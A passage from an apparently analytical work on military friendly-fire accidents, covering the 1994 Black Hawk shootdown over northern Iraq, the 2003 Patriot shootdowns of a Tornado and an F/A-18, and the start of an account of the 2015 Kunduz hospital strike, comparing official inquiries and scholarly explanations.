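The helicopters' IFF equipment could answer in several modes. Mode I was a general code, with one setting for Turkey and another for the no-fly zone. Mode II was specific to each aircraft, and Mode IV was encrypted. The Black Hawk crews kept the Turkish Mode I setting in Iraq. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely did this and that nobody had corrected them.

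Andrus attributed the F-15s' failure to get a Mode I reply to the wrong setting. Air Force analysts later disagreed. They used the equipment settings that Captain Eric Wickson, the lead F-15 pilot, had described in testimony, and found that on two of his attempts the equipment should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code. GAO accepted their finding. Eflein repeats Andrus's explanation, while Leveson and colleagues mistakenly apply the analysts' finding to Mode IV. Nobody has established why the replies did not appear.

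In Mode IV, Wickson received an encrypted friendly reply for about a second, and then nothing on two later attempts. Even that brief reply was a reason to slow down. Wickson described it as positive on the day of the shootdown, but nine days later he called it an anomaly. Andrus thought the later missing replies might have been due to the mountains, overlapping replies from the two helicopters, or a mistake or fault on either side.

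Mode II might have helped most. The airspace control order listed Modes II and IV as the main ways to identify friendly aircraft, and the Black Hawks were sending the correct Mode II codes. But the pilots' flow sheet had no codes for helicopters, and Wickson had told his wingman before the flight that they would use Modes I and IV.

The Black Hawks and F-15s also could not talk to each other by radio. The Black Hawks stayed on the enroute frequency, which AWACS controllers used for aircraft travelling to and from the no-fly zone, while the F-15s used a different frequency inside the zone. Changing frequency would not have been enough, because the F-15s had anti-jamming radios and the Black Hawks did not. The airspace control order required F-15 pilots to switch off the anti-jamming mode when they talked to certain other aircraft, but it did not list the Black Hawk among them.

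Pilkington testified that he had been told that the helicopters used the enroute frequency as a safety measure. But in October 1993 the helicopter pilots complained that coalition fighters kept locking their radars onto them, and asked for a way to talk to the fighters. Leveson and colleagues take this account from a book by Joan Piper, whose daughter died in the shootdown. The Black Hawks got suitable radios only after the accident.

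### The controllers inside the AWACS

A senior director on the AWACS supervised several controllers. The enroute controller handled aircraft on their way to and from the no-fly zone, and another officer, here called the zone controller, handled those inside it. A surveillance officer ran a separate team that identified unknown aircraft. The mission crew commander was in charge of them all.

The enroute controller normally handed an aircraft over to the zone controller when it entered the no-fly zone. Crews had stopped doing this for helicopters, probably because the flights were short and stayed near the border, and no written guidance covered controlling helicopters inside the zone. As a result, the zone controller never took charge of the Black Hawks on 14 April, although they were deep inside his area.

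The enroute controller knew the Black Hawks were flying but not where. When they left Zakhu, their pilots gave him a code name for their destination. He did not know which town it meant and did not look it up, and he thought they would stay near the border. After the accident he found the list of code names in the surveillance section of his aircraft.

The crew had also lost a visual reminder of the helicopters. An "H" on the screen marked the helicopters' track. When they flew into the mountains, their radar and IFF signals faded and the track lost its label, though the computer kept moving it at the last known speed and direction. At one point the surveillance officer placed an arrow on the senior director's screen to ask about an "H" that was no longer attached to any track. The senior director did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after 60 seconds.

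At his court-martial, the senior director said the crew had assumed the helicopters had landed somewhere. He also said commanders on the ground saw the same picture over a data link, and the crew didn't want to send them a position that might be wrong. Trying to keep the picture accurate, the crew removed the only sign that friendly helicopters might be in the area.

The crew also disagreed about whose job it was to identify unknown aircraft. The surveillance team told investigators that it was responsible only south of the 36th parallel. The controllers thought the team was responsible everywhere, and Air Force regulations supported their view for the no-fly zone.

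It was the crew's first day working together. They had trained in one simulator session instead of the required two, and that session used old maps and included no Black Hawks among the friendly aircraft. According to Andrus's opinion, which GAO reprinted, the mission crew commander had flown only once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. Experienced staff were aboard to help the new crew, but one was taking a break in the galley and another had gone to the rest area, where he read and napped.

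### Eight minutes from radar contact to missile

Most of the times below come from Eflein and are probably in GMT. The times of the helicopters' IFF replies are estimates, counted back from the shootdown using the board's analysis of the AWACS tapes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:36 | The AWACS leaves Incirlik |
| 05:22 | The Black Hawks leave Diyarbakir in Turkey |
| 06:12 | The helicopter pilots tell the AWACS crew that they are entering Iraq |
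| 06:35 | The F-15s leave Incirlik |
| 06:54 | The Black Hawks leave Zakhu and report their destination on the enroute frequency |
| 07:20 | The F-15 pilots report entering the no-fly zone on its own frequency |
| 07:22 | Wickson reports a low, slow aircraft |
| about 07:23 | The AWACS begins to receive intermittent friendly IFF replies from the helicopters |
| about 07:26 | The replies become continuous |
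| about 07:28 | The fighters and helicopters are too close together on the screens to tell apart |
| 07:29 | Wickson reports that the fighters are "engaged" |
| 07:30 | Wickson fires |

When Wickson first reported the contact, the zone controller answered "clean there", meaning that his screen showed nothing at that position. The answer was accurate, but it did not mean that the AWACS crew had checked for friendly aircraft in the area. The zone controller had not heard the helicopters' calls, which went to the enroute controller.

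Wickson flew closer and gave the position again. This time the answer was "hits there", which meant a radar return. The screen may already have shown friendly IFF replies, in which case the correct call was "paints there". Eflein attributes the answer to the zone controller, but Leveson and colleagues attribute it to the enroute controller. This matters because the enroute controller had spoken to the helicopter crews and had more reason to suspect that the return was theirs.

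The pilots then had to identify the aircraft by eye. The helicopter was in a valley, 120 to 200 feet above the ground. Wickson flew past at about 450 knots, and told investigators that he had been 1,000 feet to one side and 500 feet above. He told GAO that he had looked at it for "between 3 and 4 seconds", time for an F-15 at that speed to cover about half a mile. He stayed high for as long as he could because he worried about fire from the ground and hitting a hillside.

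Wickson decided that he had seen Hinds, Russian-built attack helicopters that Iraq used, based on their location, their failure to answer IFF queries, their camouflage and their silhouettes. The location and missing replies seemed suspicious mainly because nobody had told him that friendly helicopters might be there. The camouflage should have made him doubt the identification, because Iraqi Hinds were tan and the Black Hawks were dark green. The silhouettes were more misleading because the Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on short wings, much as a Hind carries weapons, and the pictures in the pilots' training had shown Black Hawks without these tanks.

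Wickson reported two Hinds and asked his wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, to confirm. May, the squadron commander and an instructor, passed about 2,000 feet from one helicopter, looked for two or three seconds and answered "tally two". He later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters, but Wickson thought he was confirming that they were Hinds. May had seen nothing to make him doubt Wickson's identification, so he let the attack continue. Each pilot relied partly on the other's judgement, but only Wickson had made an identification.

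At about the same time, the zone controller radioed "copy Hinds", acknowledging Wickson's message without checking whether it was right. When Wickson then announced that he was "engaged", the AWACS crew could not tell whether he was attacking or defending himself. Wickson made a last IFF query, received no reply and fired from about four nautical miles. His missile destroyed the trailing helicopter seven seconds later. May fired at the other on Wickson's instruction.

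Wickson forgot to turn on his cockpit recorder. Much of the evidence about what he saw is therefore his own testimony, which he gave while he faced possible prosecution. Leveson and colleagues warn that the pilots' explanations immediately after the shootdown differed significantly from those they gave a week later.

### The airborne commander's silence

Wickson and May should have reported the intercept to the Airborne Command Element, the officer aboard the AWACS who could have stopped the attack. They spoke only to the zone controller, but the Airborne Command Element was listening to the conversation.

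The officer testified that, once he heard the pilots identify the helicopters, he began to think about a possible Iraqi trap and tried to put together a plan. He did not believe the pilots had committed to an attack, and was surprised by how fast they acted. He had expected them to announce their intentions or ask for guidance. Like the controllers, he did not regard helicopter flights as an integral part of the operation.

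A similar intervention had worked a week earlier, around 7 April, when another officer in the same role ordered F-15 pilots to break off an attack on an Iraqi aircraft. He had worked out that the aircraft was outside the no-fly zone, and he too suspected a trap. The pilots obeyed only after several calls. That evening some of them asked him whether he was a "combat player". The director of air operations supported him and told the F-15 squadron's representative that the officer's word was final.

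Sources disagree on how much authority the pilots had to act on their own. Leveson and colleagues read the rules as requiring the airborne commander's approval before firing, while Eflein writes that the pilots did not need clearance from the AWACS. The passages GAO quotes required the pilots to report an intercept and made the airborne commander's directions final, but they contain no requirement that the pilots get his permission.

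GAO found it hard to predict whether a direct call to him would have changed the outcome. He did not know the helicopters were there. But the call would have slowed the pilots down, and the enroute controller was on the same aircraft, so there is a reasonable chance someone would have connected the two reports.

### Practical drift and diffusion of responsibility

Scott Snook, an Army lieutenant colonel who had been a victim of friendly fire, explained the accident in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). His main idea is practical drift, which the publisher, Princeton University Press, describes as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

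Planners write rules for difficult days when several units must work closely together. On most days the units barely affect one another, so some of the rules take time and seem to achieve nothing. People adapt these rules to their own work, and newcomers learn the adapted version. The changes cause no trouble until the units depend on one another again. Then each unit expects the others to follow the written rules, although it may no longer follow all of them itself.

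The AWACS crews left helicopters with the enroute controller. This probably saved work, and it was safe enough while the helicopters stayed near the border. But when the Black Hawks flew towards Irbil, it meant that no controller was following both them and the fighters. The Joint Chiefs' chairman observed that the operation had lasted more than 1,000 days and 50,000 flying hours without a major accident. This record gave people little reason to question how they worked.

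Snook attributes the AWACS crew's silence to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to feel less obliged to act when others could. Andrus found that four officers on the AWACS had access to electronic information about friendly aircraft near the contacts: the mission crew commander, the senior director, and the enroute and zone controllers. The airborne commander and the experienced staff were also on board. Each could think that someone else was watching the helicopters, so the additional people did not provide additional checks. This is one reason researchers argue over whether redundancy makes organisations safer.

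Diffusion of responsibility may explain why the enroute controller, who knew that the helicopters were flying, did not speak up. It is a weaker explanation for the zone controller, who probably did not know about them. Andrus found no evidence that any of the four had noticed the electronic information, so they may have stayed silent partly because they did not know there was a problem to leave to others.

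Snook also argued, according to Leveson and colleagues, that the pilots' expectations affected what they heard on the radio, that their training had taught them to react quickly, and that a rare chance at combat made them eager to attack.

### An accident as a loss of control

Leveson and colleagues use a model in which accidents happen because an organisation fails to enforce limits on what its people and equipment may do. They examine what people at each level of the operation had to ensure, what they believed about the situation, and what information came back to them.

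| Level | What it had to ensure | Examples of what went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and equipment | No weapon hits a friendly aircraft | The radios were incompatible and the IFF replies did not appear |
| Pilots | They know who is in the no-fly zone | The F-15 pilots believed that no friendly helicopters were there |
| AWACS crew | Pilots do not misidentify aircraft | The controllers had confused and overlapping duties |
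| Task force and its components | Procedures fit together, and commanders check that people follow them | The operations plan was out of date and nobody audited daily practice |

One failure occurred at a level of command above the task force. Pilkington had repeatedly asked the Air Force in Europe for an experienced F-15 pilot on his staff, because he saw a possible problem with the squadron's supervision. The commander he asked said he couldn't spare one. After the shootdown, an F-15 pilot joined the staff.

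This analysis has much in common with Snook's, including its description of working practices that moved gradually away from written procedure, but it puts more emphasis on what the commanders failed to do. Snook treats drift as a normal result of sensible people adapting to local conditions. Leveson and colleagues ask why nobody detected it. They conclude that Pilkington had only informal information about daily practice and that his own flights gave him a misleading impression.

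Several of the separations do not fit practical drift well. If Leveson and colleagues are right, headquarters had approved the helicopters' early entry and knew that they used the enroute frequency. There was no written rule for handing over helicopters, so the crews had no specific rule to drift from. The operations plan became wrong because no one updated it when the organisation changed. Following written procedures more closely would not have corrected these problems, which is a reason to prefer the systems analysis for the levels above the AWACS.

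The two accounts disagree about the effect of the controllers' seating. Snook linked the poor communication between the enroute and zone controllers to a broken computer terminal, which had forced a change in where they sat. Leveson and colleagues reply that enroute controllers normally kept control of the helicopters even when the two sat side by side. They accept that neighbours might have talked more, but do not think this would necessarily have helped. Their objection is convincing about the formal handover but weaker about informal talk, because a remark overheard at the next console might have been enough.

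A weakness of the method is that anyone who knows how an accident ended can describe almost every step towards it as inadequate control, and the model does not rank the steps by importance. An official at the Air Force's Air Combat Command counted more than 130 separate mistakes in this case. The list is useful for finding things to repair, but it doesn't show which repairs would have prevented the shootdown.

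### The accident board and GAO's review

The board issued its report on 27 May 1994, with 25 volumes of evidence and testimony from 137 witnesses. Andrus described the cause as a chain of events: the task force gave its components unclear guidance, the helicopters were not coordinated with other flights, the AWACS crew made mistakes, Wickson misidentified the helicopters, and May did not say that he had failed to identify them.

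GAO accepted this chain in 1997. Besides the errors about the airborne commander's role, it criticised Andrus's explanation of the missing Mode I reply. The board's legal adviser told GAO that the pilots' failure to report to the airborne commander had not seemed significant, because the commander already knew about the intercept. The board also thought discipline in the operation had declined so far that such reports might not have been common practice. But it had not learned of the director's order a week earlier reminding the F-15 squadron of this duty.

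The omission affected how those deciding on punishment saw the accident. A pilot who ignores a rule that everyone has forgotten is less to blame than one who ignores a recent reminder. GAO could not confirm that May had been at the meeting where the director gave the order, although officials said the whole fighter community knew about it.

After the shootdown, the Air Force and the Defense Department made hundreds of changes. They put helicopter flight times in the air tasking order, restricted attacks on Iraqi helicopters and painted white stripes on the Black Hawks' rotor blades. The Air Force retrained and recertified every AWACS crew. Many of these changes closed a particular gap between two groups. The task force also gained an Air Force colonel whose only job was to command the air component. His predecessor had held two other commands at the same time.

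### Discipline and the court-martial

Air Force officials investigated 14 officers through two commands. The inquiry into the AWACS crew led to charges of dereliction of duty against the mission crew commander, the senior director, the two controllers and the airborne commander. Only the senior director, Captain Jim Wang, went to a court-martial, which acquitted him. The other four received letters of reprimand. US Deadly Events' *Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks, No. Iraq* cites a New York Times report of the verdict from 21 June 1995.

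The pilots' own wing commander conducted the inquiry into the pilots and task force officials. He relied on the board's evidence and took no new testimony. He charged May with dereliction of duty and negligent homicide, but did not charge Wickson, because he thought Wickson had reasonably understood "tally two" as confirmation.

The wing commander had held May responsible for misleading Wickson. A military judge then held a hearing on the charges against May and concluded that Wickson had probably announced the attack before May answered, which would have relieved May of his duty to identify the helicopters independently. The judge recommended dropping the charges, and the Air Force did so. Because of these two findings, neither pilot stood trial.

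Both pilots received letters of reprimand. Pilkington received a letter of admonition, which is milder, and lost his command. Two other task force officials received letters of admonition or counselling. In August 1995, six days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force's chief of staff decided that several officers' personnel records did not reflect their failures. He barred the two pilots from flying duties for three years, and barred three members of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

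### Whether the pilots were to blame

A simpler interpretation is that two pilots shot down helicopters they had not properly identified, and the Air Force should have punished them for it. An officer investigating the AWACS crew came close to calling the pilots' error the real cause when he advised against charging the crew with homicide, on the grounds that the misidentification was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act". An Air Force task force attributed the accident to the AWACS crew's poor awareness of the situation and the pilots' mistake, and denied that it revealed a wider problem in the service.

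There is strong evidence against the pilots. Wickson saw no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour. He acknowledged to GAO that the helicopters could have been Syrian or Iranian Hinds, so even correctly identifying them as Hinds would not have proved they were Iraqi. The operation's ground-based mission director said the fighters had time to return to Turkey, refuel and come back before the helicopters could have left the no-fly zone. May told GAO that, in hindsight, "We should have taken another pass".

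Pilkington suspected that Wickson and May hurried because they wanted a shootdown. F-16 pilots had made the operation's only previous fighter kill, and two F-16s were due to enter the zone 10 to 15 minutes after the F-15s. If Wickson and May had consulted their superiors, he said, they would have lost their chance. This is one commander's opinion, and he came under investigation too. But it explains the speed of the attack better than danger does, since both pilots said that the helicopters had not threatened them.

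It is less clear whether the pilots broke the rules of engagement. The rules allowed them to destroy any Iraqi military aircraft north of the 36th parallel, whatever it was doing. Andrus wrote that Wickson had acted within them. Eflein replies that the rules required a positive identification, so a pilot who made an inadequate pass had arguably not met the condition for firing. She also blames the rules themselves. If they had required a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent, the pilots would not have been allowed to fire at two helicopters flying slowly away from the Kurdish security zone.

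Eflein also considers the accident foreseeable. If Piper reports it correctly, the helicopter pilots' complaint about fighters locking onto them supports her view. Commanders knew that fighters and helicopters shared the area and could not speak to each other. The commanders were relying on fighter pilots with little training in recognising Army helicopters to identify them by sight at high speed.

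The pilots' carelessness and the divided information both help explain the shootdown. A second, slower pass might have prevented it even if the AWACS crew had stayed silent. The enroute controller could very probably have prevented it with one sentence, despite the pilots' eagerness to fire. The case for punishing the pilots is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't explain why they had to find out for themselves what others in the same operation already knew.

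It is also clearer here than for the Vincennes, whose captain might have fired anyway, that combining the facts would have prevented the attack. No reasonable commander would have allowed it after connecting the radar contacts with the missing fact that two American helicopters were flying in the area.

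## Patriot missile batteries and allied aircraft, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. On 2 April another battery fired at what its screens showed as an Iraqi missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

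In both cases, Patriot's software classified the aircraft before any soldier judged it, so a machine filled one of the roles in distributed command. The Patriot crews correctly read screens that showed the wrong classification, whereas the Vincennes crew misread the airliner's altitude, which the ship's computers had right.

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted cabin where soldiers watch the radar tracks. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that an operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s.

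The batteries were in the region to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, according to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's emissions.

### How the Tornado became a missile

The Tornado was the second of a pair and had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet. An RAF board of inquiry examined the wreckage and flight data and shared evidence with US Army investigators. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings.

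Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

An encrypted (Mode 4) IFF reply would still have prevented the classification. The Patriot crew queried the track and got no answer, although their Mode 4 equipment was working. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground crew had checked the equipment before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. It ruled out the navigator having switched the IFF off.

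The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor. But if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado would not have replied in Mode 1 either.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, so they knew little about the air traffic around them. The board thought they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF if they had known more about that traffic.

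The operators had about a minute to decide. FlightGlobal reports that they were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction, which suggests that the wrong label lasted longer than the minute they had to decide.

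These conditions depended on one another. Because there was no IFF response, the system's broad criteria led it to label the track a missile. That label brought the track under the self-defence rules, which let the battery fire on its own authority. The poor radio link kept the crew from receiving information that might have contradicted the label, and their training discouraged them from waiting to see whether it changed.

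Other people in the coalition knew that aircraft were returning to that base. The air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Patriots. The Tornado crew followed the published speeds and heights for their return, but the planners who wrote those procedures had not allowed for the positions of the batteries and the areas their missiles covered. There was a separate procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the crew did not know that theirs had failed.

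US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower explanation. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules of engagement and without negligence. The British findings are more useful for prevention, because some transponders will always fail and this battery had no other reliable way to recognise a friendly aircraft.

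### The F/A-18 and the order to make ready

Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but no one was injured. Ding (2024) writes in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them. UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last email home, named avoiding the batteries as one of his main concerns.

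Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on White's death (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). The public summary stated that two batteries had misidentified his aircraft as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. It did not explain why the batteries made the mistake, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

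The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* describes a history of the war written by the Army command in charge of the Patriots. The command wrote that electronic signals had interfered with one another in "cluttered cyberspace", and that this could have contributed to the shootdown. Hawley is more definite, writing that electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist.

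After the Tornado was shot down, some units kept their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, because commanders wanted a second look before any shot. This precaution failed when the false missile appeared. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but in automatic mode the first available launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The interceptor used its own seeker for the final approach and, with no ballistic missile to find, homed in on White's aircraft.

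*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives more detail, mostly from unnamed sources. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion earlier in the war but had left before the shootdown. By his account, Echo Battery's screens showed a missile that several batteries were tracking and that was due to land on Echo itself. Battalion headquarters confirmed the track. An operator could have called up the target's speed, which distinguishes a missile from an aircraft, but the Patriots launched before anyone checked.

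The screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, then relabelled the other F/A-18 in White's flight as a missile. Alpha's officers had received an order to launch, but they had more time because they were further back. They waited to examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived.

Riggs and Central Command describe a real aircraft that was mislabelled, while Hawley describes a phantom radar track that happened to be near a real aircraft. The difference matters because an IFF query can clear a mislabelled aircraft but not a phantom, which has no transponder to reply. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators had much weaker evidence than the tapes from the Vincennes had provided.

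### How several radars can agree on a missile that is not there

Theodore Postol, a weapons scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a mechanism in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. The Army has not confirmed this mechanism.

A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. Suppose that two Patriot radars in the same operating mode are tracking one aircraft. A pulse from the second radar can bounce off the aircraft and reach the first radar slightly after the first radar's own echo. The first radar treats the late pulse as an echo from something further away. The extra distance is

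d = (c × Δt) / 2,

where c is the speed of light and Δt is the delay between the two arrivals. The division by two is there because a normal echo travels out and back. Postol's example uses a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, which puts the ghost 15 kilometres beyond the aircraft. If the radar is looking upwards, an object further along the same line is also higher. At certain aircraft altitudes and distances between the radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile such as Iraq's Al Samoud.

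The hypothesis fits the Army's references to interference, and Ding accepts that this kind of ghost track partly explains the F/A-18 incident, though not the Tornado incident. According to MIT Technology Review, John Pike, director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, argued that the Army had not foreseen the problem because it did not train in peacetime with batteries placed as they were in the war.

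If Postol is right, each radar could have been creating the other's false track, so two batteries that both reported a missile did not confirm each other. This would be a common-source error, in which several reviews agree only because they share a fault. The battalion's confirmation would have added little if headquarters was looking at tracks from the same radars.

People in the force knew about the false tracks before the invasion. In Kuwait, Riggs saw an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the battalion's operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers said they had nearly fired on a Navy F-18. An officer wrote daily reports on the false tracks, which he said went to higher command. A battery in Jordan had also seen them. According to an internal Army briefing that Pike found on a public Army website, nobody had passed this on to the Patriot units supporting the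 Marines in Kuwait, and sharing it could have reduced the problem.

*"HUNDREDS" OF PATRIOT FALSE ALARMS* (2004), which draws on Riggs's reporting, says that soldiers had only malfunctioning mobile phones to ask other batteries whether a target was real. White's father complained that nobody had told Navy and Air Force pilots that Patriot screens were showing friendly aircraft as missiles. The information was split between groups, although much of it concerned the reliability of the equipment. A crew that knew how often the missile symbol was false had a reason to check the target's speed first.

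### What the Defense Science Board found

The task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004, and its full report is classified. In the public summary, it called Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the task force judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. It also identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents, but warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

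Mode IV had performed very poorly. The same weakness had appeared in many training exercises, and the task force "remains puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. Patriot had also targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 evaluation, and an April 2002 exercise produced more simulated attacks on friendly forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

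The second shortfall was in situational awareness across the whole air-defence network, including AWACS and the Navy's Aegis ships. The systems lacked the communication links to exchange data and the means to match their tracks, but commanders tended to assume that they routinely did both. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with its own battalion as its closest connection. The network's design thus contained an assumed check, because people relied on an exchange of information that was not taking place.

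Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not this war. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine missiles, a ratio the Defense Science Board rounds to 4,000 to one. With so many flights, even a rare error produces many false alarms. If one sortie in a thousand had generated a false missile track, crews would have seen 41 false missiles and nine real ones. The task force recommended repairing Mode IV, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control.

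### Operators trained to trust the system

Hawley traces the excessive trust to the system's origins. Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly objects it could misidentify as targets. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among aircraft. Early studies found its software "brittle", or unreliable in unusual or ambiguous cases, and the Army initially told crews not to use automatic mode.

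That caution faded after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley writes that the apparent success made the Army complacent, and that it then cut operators' training and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers. But the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* records that Patriots reacted to false targets in January 1991, during the war, and that units later switched to manual mode so operators could decide when to fire.

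In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the Army's system and training developers. After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes the laboratory's two-part answer. Designers had automated every function they could and left operators to supervise the rest, a job people do badly. Crews then relied on the automation uncritically, as their training and commanders had encouraged them to. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "blind faith in technology" and training that emphasised rote drills over critical thinking. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

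Hawley had been warning of this for a decade, so he had a reason to favor the explanation. But the British board independently found that crews learned to trust the system, and the Army's board reached a similar conclusion about their training.

### Software, training or the network

Ding puts most of the blame on how the Army bought its software. Raytheon developed Patriot in a fixed sequence, often called a waterfall, in which soldiers tested the software only when it was nearly finished and expensive to change. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or added it to operators' training. Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have done much better, because they would still have had very little time and information to overrule Patriot's classification.

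If Riggs's sources are right, the events of April 2003 suggest that better training could have helped after all. Alpha Battery's officers had the same software and did not fire. The next day, Echo Battery's screens showed 15 missiles at once while the crew had no contact with headquarters. The crew had authority to shoot but held back because they no longer trusted the system. The British board thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. However, Alpha Battery also had more time than Echo had on the night White died.

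Hawley accepts much of Ding's case and criticises the same development process. He differs mainly in how much he expects from operators with real expertise. He thinks such expertise takes years to acquire, and Army postings seldom allow enough time.

The network explanation is strongest for the Tornado. The battery had almost no outside information, and a commander who knew that friendly aircraft were descending on that route would very probably have held fire. The explanation must be qualified for the F/A-18, because that battery was in contact with its headquarters, which made things worse by confirming the false track and giving the order that released the missiles. More links between Patriot units would not have corrected an error that their radars shared. The crew needed information from a different source, such as an AWACS picture of where the Navy's aircraft were, but the task force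 found that the links for this did not exist.

Both shootdowns began when the software misclassified an aircraft, so a better classifier is the most direct remedy. But a force that flies thousands of sorties for each enemy missile has to expect some misclassifications, and in 2003 the soldiers assigned to catch them had learned not to look for them.

The Army's board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missiles in flight. Hawley called this hindsight, since the crew believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile and had followed their training. After White's death the Air Force, which controlled Patriot engagements, barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this left Patriot effectively unable to fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission.

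The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement, and began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of Patriot's software upgrades, particularly when crews met situations their training had not covered.

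## The Kunduz hospital strike, 2015

On 3 October 2015 a US Air Force AC-130U gunship fired for about 30 minutes on a hospital trauma centre in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, also known as Doctors Without Borders) ran the hospital, and by its count the attack killed 42 people, 14 of them MSF staff. The crew believed they were firing on a government compound that Afghan forces had reported to be under Taliban control. That compound was about 400 metres from the hospital.

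Time pressure explains much less here than in the earlier cases. The Patriot operators had about a minute to judge the Tornado, but the gunship's crew watched their target for most of the 68 minutes before they fired. The target was also a building that had been in the Pentagon's no-strike database for almost a year.

The fullest public account is the *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2015), which Major General William Hickman wrote for General John Campbell, the commander of US and NATO forces in Afghanistan. US Central Command released it in April 2016 with most of the names and many of the times redacted. The gunship recorded its crew's conversations, so there is much better evidence of what they told one another than there was for the crew of the Vincennes. Investigators relied largely on the ground commander's own statements to establish his reasoning.

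Two headquarters at Bagram Airfield were involved. A special operations task force (the "ground headquarters") directed the American soldiers in Kunduz, and a separate air component (the "air headquarters") directed the gunship.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 October, about 18:00 | Afghan forces give the US ground commander the coordinates of the intended target |
| 18:47 | Air headquarters emails the gunship data that include the hospital's location |
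| 21:09 | The gunship's data link fails |
| about 22:20 | The crew reacts to a missile threat |
| 3 October, 01:00 | The crew begins to observe the hospital |
| about 02:02 | The ground commander requests the strike |
| 02:07 | The crew radios the target's coordinates to air headquarters |
| 02:08 | The gunship opens fire |
| about 02:19 | MSF staff begin to call US officials |
| 02:25 or 02:33 | Staff at ground headquarters realise that the target is the hospital |
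| 02:37 | The gunship fires its last round at the hospital |
| 02:38 | The order to cease fire reaches the crew |

### What the force knew about the hospital

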